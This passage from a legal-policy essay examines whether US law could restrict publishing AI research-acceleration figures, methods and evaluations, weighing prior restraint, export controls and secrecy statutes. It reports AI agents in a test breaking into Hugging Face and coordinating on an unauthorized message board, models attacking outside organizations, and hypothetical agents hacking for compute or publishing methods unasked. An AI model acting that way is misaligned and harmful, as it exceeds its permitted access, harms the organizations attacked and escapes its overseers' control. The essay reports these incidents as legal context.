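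EFF, which backed Bernstein in the 1990s, takes the other side. In a post about the Anthropic dispute, it argues that restrictions on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old restrictions on encryption. (The post mistakenly calls the Commerce letter an executive order.) EFF considers export controls especially easy to abuse when one department imposes them without clear standards, and notes that other models with similar hacking abilities faced no such controls.

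EFF relies on the encryption cases, but that argument is weaker because the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor. Its better argument, which does not depend on whether anyone can read model weights, is that "freedom of expression requires access to these tools." In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although ink expresses nothing, because a government that can burden the tools of publishing can burden publishers. People now use models to write, translate and do research. The counterargument is that Minnesota singled out the press, while an export control on a model that can break into computers is aimed at the break-ins. EFF accepts that cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules.

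A developer might not gain much by establishing that weights are speech. If a control targets what a model does when it runs, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, and courts have upheld restrictions on the DVD-copying program and on TikTok under that test. Speech status would make a larger difference to procedure, because a licensing rule for speech, unlike one for a machine part, needs clear standards and, if it depends on content, the Freedman safeguards.

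The legal scholar Jeffrey Vagle proposes building First Amendment safeguards into controls on AI models, whether or not model weights are protected speech. The case for doing so is strong, because officials will have to act before the courts settle that question. If such safeguards had applied in June 2026, the Commerce Department would have had to state in advance what makes a model too dangerous to share, and then show a judge within days that Fable 5 met that description.

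## Which publications about AI research acceleration could be restricted

The government has not yet gone to court to stop a publication about research acceleration, so the three cases below are hypothetical. In each one, the publisher has no government contract, holds no government secrets and has made no promises to the government. Officials learn of the publication a few days before it comes out. They can ask a federal judge for an injunction, as they did in 1971 and 1979, or the Commerce Department can try sending an export-control letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June 2026.

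The government would start from a weak legal position if it tried to restrict publications about AI research acceleration. Jacobs (2005), in *A Troubling Equation in Contracts for Government Funded Scientific Research*, wrote that privately funded science is private speech, and that the government cannot "classify" it without a court order, which judges grant only in extreme circumstances. She thought the government would carry the same heavy burden even for nuclear data that is secret from its creation. Her rule is slightly too strong, because patent secrecy orders and export licensing don't require a judge's approval, but neither ordinarily applies to research that its author simply publishes.

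### A laboratory posts an acceleration figure

Suppose a laboratory plans to announce that its models now lead 60% of its research, up from 26% three months earlier. Nobody could build anything with that number, so the government would have to argue that it is dangerous because of what rivals would conclude from it. After Hiroshima, foreign physicists knew that an atomic bomb was possible, so they no longer risked working on something that couldn't be built. A jump to 60% might likewise convince the Chinese government that research agents are worth a huge investment. A government that thought it was about to fall permanently behind might also cut safety testing, steal model weights or, in the worst case, attack a data center. CIA director John Ratcliffe has already compared the most powerful models to digital nuclear weapons, at a Washington conference in June, according to Antipov (2026),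 in the Russian-language *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе*.

Fear of an arms race is reasonable, but it cannot meet the Stewart test. For the figure to damage the country, a foreign government would have to believe it, change its plans because of it, build something dangerous sooner and then use it. Foreign officials could decide differently at every step, so the damage would be neither direct nor certain. A government that learns how fast its rival is moving may even be more willing to negotiate limits. Rivals also have less to learn from the figure than foreign physicists had in 1945, because Anthropic has been publishing similar numbers for months.

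The laboratory could also argue that its figure bears on a political debate. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that President Trump has dismissed such calls as "negative forces." People on both sides need to know how fast research is accelerating. A judge reviewing an order to suppress the figure would wonder whether officials wanted to keep it from China or from American voters.

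Government lawyers would do better to ask courts to apply strict scrutiny while deferring to the government's national security judgment, as the Ninth Circuit deferred to the FBI in *Twitter v. Garland*. But Twitter wanted to publish the number of national security demands it had received from the government, whereas an AI laboratory would be publishing figures about its own research.

They might also call the figure commercial speech, which the government may regulate more freely. The core of this category is speech that only proposes a sale. When a company mixes sales talk with information, courts consider whether the text is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the company had an economic motive. A sales brochure containing the figure would meet the first test, but a research post would not. California, where Anthropic is based, has used a broader definition.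 In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), its supreme court held that Nike's public defense of conditions in its suppliers' factories could be commercial speech, because the company was making factual claims about its own operations in order to sell shoes. The US Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but then dismissed the case without ruling.

The commercial speech label would give officials only limited help. Nike's opponent was suing over claims that he said were false, and the government may ban misleading commercial speech outright. Under *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), it may restrict true commercial statements about a lawful business only if the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and is no broader than necessary. In 1976 the Court had struck down a Virginia law that kept pharmacists from advertising drug prices. Virginia feared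 that customers would use the true prices unwisely, and the Court held that a state may not keep people ignorant for that reason. Officials would be making much the same argument if they restricted a true percentage because they feared what readers would do with it.

Securities law could delay the post. A company preparing to sell shares to the public must limit publicity that might raise interest in the shares before investors have the official prospectus. It may generally keep releasing the kind of factual business information it has regularly released before, so a laboratory that has reported its figure every quarter faces less legal risk than one that first reports a figure just before the sale.

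A judge would almost certainly refuse to block the laboratory from publishing the figure. The main uncertainty is whether a temporary order would first delay publication by a week or two.

### A university or laboratory describes a method

Suppose a university team, or a laboratory more open than most, has written a paper on automating part of AI research. The paper explains how to have thousands of agents propose changes to a model's training, test each change on small models, and combine the ones that work. In a week, the agents found improvements that had taken people two months to find. The paper includes the code that runs the agents.

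This is the government's best case of the three, because the paper is closer to Morland's hydrogen-bomb article than to a history of the Vietnam War. A foreign laboratory with enough chips could follow its instructions. Each improved model could then run the next round of research, so a few months saved might grow into a larger gain. The government could not retract the paper after publication, and Judge Warren, ruling on Morland's article in 1979, accepted that speeding up another country's work counts as damage.

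Researchers barred from publishing a method would reply that someone else will soon find it anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten other laboratories are working on the problem and each has a 4% chance of solving it in any given month. The chance that at least one succeeds within six months, about as long as *The Progressive* was under court order, is 1 − 0.96^60, or 91%. This is the right calculation only if whoever succeeds also publishes. If officials are worried about one laboratory in China, and the other nine would keep the method to themselves, the chance that the Chinese laboratory finds it within six months is 1 − 0.96^6, or 22%. The order would then probably still be keeping the method from that laboratory after six months. A judge should therefore ask the government which rival it fears and how close that rival is, because evidence that the field as a whole is close would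 not settle the matter for either side.

A method is also of little use without computing power, which the government can restrict without restricting speech. On November 15 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule against foreign companies that evade chip controls by renting computing power in third countries (BIS 2026). Courts applying strict scrutiny ask whether a measure less restrictive of speech would achieve the government's goal, and chip controls are an obvious candidate. The government could answer that restricted chips still get through. Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, helped get restricted chips to China. Chip controls are therefore imperfect, but so is censorship, because a censored paper would also get out.

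The government's biggest problem is that the harm would not be immediate in any ordinary sense. A rival would need at least months to reproduce the method, run it, train a new model with the results and find a damaging use for the model. The government would have to persuade the judge either to treat the acceleration itself as the damage, as Judge Warren did, or to replace the Stewart test with Judge Hand's formula, which weighs a harm by both its size and its probability. Even under that formula, the government would have to offer some evidence of the probability.

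The government would have a much stronger case against a paper whose method was dangerous as soon as somebody ran it. If the paper's AI agents improved themselves by breaking into other companies' computers for extra processing power, and the authors published the working tools, attacks could follow within days. A judge might well order the authors to withhold those tools and let them publish the rest.

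Even in the ordinary case, a court could treat a paper's code differently from its prose, because a restriction on what code does has to pass only intermediate scrutiny. Researchers might win the right to publish their explanation at once but spend another year litigating over the code.

To avoid court, the Commerce Department might amend its rules to remove AI research methods from the exclusions for published information and fundamental research, as it did with encryption software in 1996. Every author would then need a license. If the rule had no clear standards or deadlines, it would probably fail for the reasons two Ninth Circuit judges gave in *Bernstein*, though the court withdrew their opinion. But Bernstein first asked for permission in 1992, and the government did not drop its license requirement until 2000. A similar delay could be enough for an official who only wanted to hold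 back methods for a couple of years, even if the government lost the lawsuit.

A judge would probably refuse a lasting injunction against the paper, though this is much less certain than for the figure. A temporary order is likely, because in both 1971 and 1979 the first judge the government asked issued one.

### An outside evaluator publishes its own measurements

In the third case, a nonprofit buys ordinary access to the models of four American companies. It gives researchers the same tasks with and without each model and publishes a table of how much time each model saves.

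This table would compare companies, which a single company's figure does not do. The government could argue that the comparison would show a foreign intelligence service which company leads and therefore whose weights to steal. The nonprofit could answer that anyone with four subscriptions can run the same test, whether in Shanghai or Berkeley. An order against publishing the table would mainly keep the results from Americans.

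The nonprofit could also say that it is checking the government's work. CBS News reported that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of the government's voluntary pre-release reviews, or even say who took part. Voters who want to know whether officials are letting through models that speed up AI research therefore have to rely on outsiders' measurements. In 1971 Justice White was careful to distinguish other restraints from a ban on "publishing information about the affairs of government," and the nonprofit could plausibly say that its table partly consists of such information.

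An evaluator defending its right to publish a table of scores should win about as easily as the laboratory with its figure. The practical limits on evaluators come from the promises they make to get better access, such as METR's agreement to let Anthropic redact its report. If an evaluator tested a model for a federal agency under a confidentiality agreement, courts would apply the test they use for former CIA officers, which is much easier for the government to meet. Evaluators may also hold material more sensitive than scores, such as the exact prompts that got a model to do something dangerous. That material is closer to a method, and an evaluator could withhold it without weakening its table much.

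New laws may give officials informal influence over what evaluators publish. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess the largest developers. According to CNA, an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. Neither CNA's account nor Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) mentions any limit on what evaluators could publish. But an evaluator that needed its registration to stay in business might hesitate to publish a figure that the department disliked. A threat to cancel its registration for publishing would be unlawful coercion under *Vullo*, but the evaluator would have to prove that an official had made the threat. Congress could reduce the problem by listing the only grounds on which officials may refuse or cancel a registration.

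### Whether it matters that an AI wrote the text

AI companies increasingly have their models draft reports and papers, so a government lawyer might argue that the text is nobody's speech. Mark and Scher think this would usually fail. They argue that a model is a tool, like a paintbrush, and that a person who uses it to say something is speaking. They concede that a painter controls her brush more closely than a user controls a model, but doubt that a court would treat the result as unintended speech. A company that reads a draft written by Claude, approves it and posts it under its own name can make the even simpler argument that it has adopted every sentence as its own.

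Readers have First Amendment rights too. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it. The Americans who wanted the mail could win even if its foreign authors had no First Amendment rights. By the same reasoning, readers could object to an order that kept a paper from them, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

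A harder case is an AI agent that posts its own research method on a public forum without being asked. Mark and Scher find no precedent for giving an individual nonhuman speech rights and leave open whether courts ever will. The company would struggle to claim the post as its own speech if it had not known about it. That would leave only the readers' rights, and *Lamont* is weak support for them because a person had chosen to send the mail in that case. Officials who asked the company to take the post down and fix the agent would have a fairly strong legal position, but they would lose it if the company then decided to publish the method itself.

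### Mark and Scher's case for classifying AI research

Congress has made one kind of information, about nuclear weapons and materials, secret from its creation, and it is unclear whether it could do the same for AI research. Mark and Scher's study of September 2025 comes closest to a legal plan for doing so. They suggest that chips may be the "fissile material of the future" and compare algorithmic advances to nuclear science. Under their scheme, designated agencies could classify AI research done outside the government, and anyone who published it would face consequences like those for publishing other classified information. They call this policy "sound" but say they don't specifically endorse making it a priority.

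By their own analysis, research classification would be hard to defend. They conclude that it would be a classic prior restraint, their term for an outright ban as opposed to a licensing rule, and that the government would have to meet the Stewart test. In their view, labeling a paper restrains nobody until officials enforce the label. They find no clear precedent for a restraint based on speculative risks, "even existential ones."

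Congress could try to avoid the Stewart test by punishing publication afterward. White said in 1971 that he would uphold some convictions where he would refuse an injunction, but he was discussing the government's own secrets. For information people discover themselves, the better guide is *Smith v. Daily Mail Publishing* (1979). Two West Virginia newspapers had learned the name of a fourteen-year-old accused of killing a classmate by asking witnesses, the police and a prosecutor. They printed it without the court permission that state law required. The Supreme Court held that a state may not punish the publication of lawfully obtained, truthful information about a matter of public significance unless doing so is necessary to further an interest "of the highest order." National security is such an interest, but prosecutors would still have to show that punishing this paper served it.

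Mark and Scher also note that the government rarely prosecutes leaks of nuclear data, partly because a trial may reveal more secrets. An AI secrecy law would have the same weakness.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Mark and Scher thought an AI secrecy law would be harder to defend than a nuclear one because there had been "no demonstration of AI destruction," which is no longer quite true. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and had coordinated it on a message board nobody had authorized. The same summer, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests.

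A government lawyer could now tell a judge that AI agents have escaped their developers' control and attacked real companies, which was mostly a prediction in 2025. But the attacks did far less harm than a secrecy law would be meant to prevent. The law firm Baker Botts found in November that none of the incidents disclosed by the leading laboratories had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

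More importantly, publication did not cause these incidents. Companies had developed the agents in private and failed to test and contain them adequately. The incidents are good evidence for containment rules, but they would support a secrecy law only if the government could also show that a published method would soon let another developer build agents that cause worse incidents. If anything, they strengthen the case for publishing acceleration figures, since people now have a concrete reason to ask whether laboratories are moving faster than they can safely test.

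Even experts who want the government to prepare for automated AI research are unsure how dangerous it would be. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, reports empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but says it is less clear how much this would speed up AI capabilities or create severe risks. A judge applying the Stewart test could not find, on that evidence, that damage was certain.

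### Who would have the authority

Mark and Scher say that no agency now has the power to classify private AI research. They rely on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop a plan to push power companies from coal toward cleaner sources. A president might turn to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to fill its orders first, but its purpose is to secure supplies for national defense, which has little to do with keeping knowledge from spreading.

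They are probably right, but they also wrote that no agency could restrict access to advanced models. Nine months later, the Commerce Department used an export law to cut off access to two of Anthropic's models. No judge has said that it had the authority to do so. The episode shows that officials may act on doubtful legal grounds and settle the dispute before a court can test them.

A clear statute would remove this objection and Justice Marshall's 1971 complaint that the executive was asking judges to make law, but the First Amendment objections would remain.

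### What the law would have to define

Restricted Data is a workable category partly because bomb design is a narrow subject that few people study for any purpose other than building bombs. But AI research is general-purpose engineering. If Congress copied the nuclear wording and covered "all data concerning" the use of AI to improve AI, the law would impose secrecy on programming textbooks, homework assignments, Anthropic's 26% figure, and a blog post about getting a chatbot to find bugs in training code.

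Congress could try a numerical threshold instead. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long used published limits, such as encryption key length or processor speed, so that companies can tell what is covered while the government keeps its testing methods secret. This works for products because their properties can be measured, but a paper has no comparable number. Congress might cover methods that halve the time needed for some research task, but authors would often learn how much time a method saves only after others had tried it, and a method that halves the time on one system may save nothing on another.

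The remaining option is to define restricted information by the harm it could cause. The Anthropic draft does this for models. According to CNA, the government could block a model only when it could foresee a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control causing more than $1 billion in losses, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, in the near future. A secrecy law with the same threshold would be far narrower than the Atomic Energy Act and much easier to defend. But it would cover few publications about research acceleration, because a paper on faster training seldom creates an imminent risk of such harm.

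A poor definition could also violate the Due Process Clause, which forbids criminal laws so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what is illegal. Courts are stricter about vagueness when the law restricts speech. Requiring prosecutors to prove a guilty state of mind can sometimes save a loosely worded law. The Supreme Court upheld the Espionage Act's phrase "national defense" in *Gorin v. United States* (1941) because the act required bad faith. The nuclear secrecy law also punishes a person who merely has "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to help a foreign nation. In an AI law, that phrase would cover nearly every useful paper, because researchers who publish a good method always have reason to believe that foreign laboratories will use it. A law that required an actual intent to help a foreign military would be much safer constitutionally, but it would not cover researchers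 who lack that intent, even if their papers worry officials.

### Procedure

Mark and Scher worry that an agency regulating AI would be too slow. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule 90 more. An agency that wants to collect information from ten or more companies needs a separate approval, which they say can take up to 208 days. The steps they list add up to 268 days, because the 208 figure omits 60 days of review at the end. They want Congress to exempt research classification from all these requirements.

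The exemptions would let officials make rules faster, while the Freedman safeguards limit how long a particular author waits for an answer. If Congress granted only the exemptions, officials could ban a new category of research overnight and leave its authors waiting for years. The exemptions would also remove authors' chance to object to a badly drawn category before it takes effect. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) calls for First Amendment protections in any licensing system for weights, and the argument is stronger for papers, which are plainly speech.

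The secrecy law with the best chance in court would exclude statistics, opinions and general descriptions. The government could delay publication of a specific set of technical instructions for perhaps ten days, and within that time it would have to prove to a judge that publication would cause a defined catastrophe. The publisher's lawyer and at least one independent expert would see all the evidence. A court order blocking publication would lapse if anyone else published the method, or after a few months unless the government proved its case again with new evidence. Officials might find that the law never applied to any paper, and they would then press Congress for a broader one.

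Even a valid law might not keep much information secret. Mark and Scher admit that enforcement would be difficult, because people can share AI research, and do some of it, on their own computers. They mention Jack Teixeira, who leaked Top Secret assessments of the war in Ukraine on Discord in 2023 even though the government already controlled those documents. Congress also cannot silence researchers in other countries. Antipov doubted that the June restrictions on American models would help national security when a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, had just released GLM-5.2.

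### Reporting instead of secrecy

If officials mainly want to know how fast AI research is accelerating, they can require companies to tell them. Such a rule gives the government information, and a company that reports its figures in confidence remains free to publish them. Fist and colleagues recommend giving the government and the public more information about automated research. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was revising her FRONTIER Act to require companies to disclose their use of AI to build new models largely without people, and to let auditors examine that use.

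Reporting rules also raise a First Amendment question, because the amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism, because the reports forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A requirement to report the share of research tasks that a model led would be easier to defend if it covered facts in a standard form. A requirement to explain whether the company thinks its pace is safe would be closer to the California law.

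Congress should also state that companies keep the right to publish any information they report to the government. Otherwise an agency could classify the figures it collects and cite *Twitter v. Garland* to claim that they had become part of a confidential government process. The company would have the better argument, since it had the figures before the government did, but it would have to make that argument in court.

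Officials who want to keep methods away from rivals can help the owners guard them. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described an October proposal to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) help companies stop foreign developers from copying their models by querying those models on a large scale. A company that doesn't want its methods copied will welcome such help, but the help doesn't stop a company that chooses to publish.

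### Bills and orders so far

No public bill or order appears intended to stop Americans from publishing figures, methods or measurements about AI research. This finding is tentative because Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September, and the White House has kept its framework for reviewing models secret.

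The closest thing to an exception is probably the bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 to separate American AI from China's. It would prohibit exporting AI technology and intellectual property to China. Officials and courts would have to decide whether the bill treats a paper on a public website as an export, and a broad reading would raise all the same problems as Bernstein.

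The other proposals mostly concern models. A House bill of July 2026 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The Anthropic draft would require developers to publish safety plans and reports on new models, and would leave any decision to shut down a model to a federal judge in Washington. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explained that the November rule on chips also removed the Biden administration's export control on model weights. Congress and the agencies were moving toward more disclosure and tighter control of hardware.

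The table shows how far each legal instrument likely applies to privately generated information. Every row except the one on secrecy agreements covers a publisher that has made no promises to the government.

| Instrument | Figures and outside measurements | Methods explained in prose | Code and model weights | Employees' warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification by executive order | No | No | No | No |
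| Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act | No | Only for nuclear weapons, nuclear material or nuclear energy | Same as for methods | Only if they reveal such data |
| Secrecy order on a patent application | No | Only if someone applies for a patent | Code only, and only if someone applies for a patent | No |
| Export licensing under current rules | No, once published | Not once published; private transfers abroad may need a license | Mostly not once published, with exceptions for some encryption and gun files; private transfers may need a license | No |
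| Injunction without a new statute | Almost certainly fails | Probably fails, perhaps after a temporary order | Uncertain; depends on what the code does and how soon | Almost certainly fails |
| Espionage Act prosecution | Very doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Very doubtful |
| Secrecy agreement with the government | Covers what the signer learned through government access; review may reach further | Same as for figures | Same as for figures | Must often go through review first; classified facts can be cut |
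| Official request backed by a threat | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful if the material is speech, which is unsettled for weights | Unlawful |
| Mandatory confidential reporting | Probably valid for facts | Probably valid, with protection for trade secrets | Probably valid | Doubtful if it compels opinions |
| New AI secrecy statute | Probably invalid | Valid, if at all, only for instructions that would soon cause a catastrophe | More likely valid, if aimed at what the code does | Almost certainly invalid |
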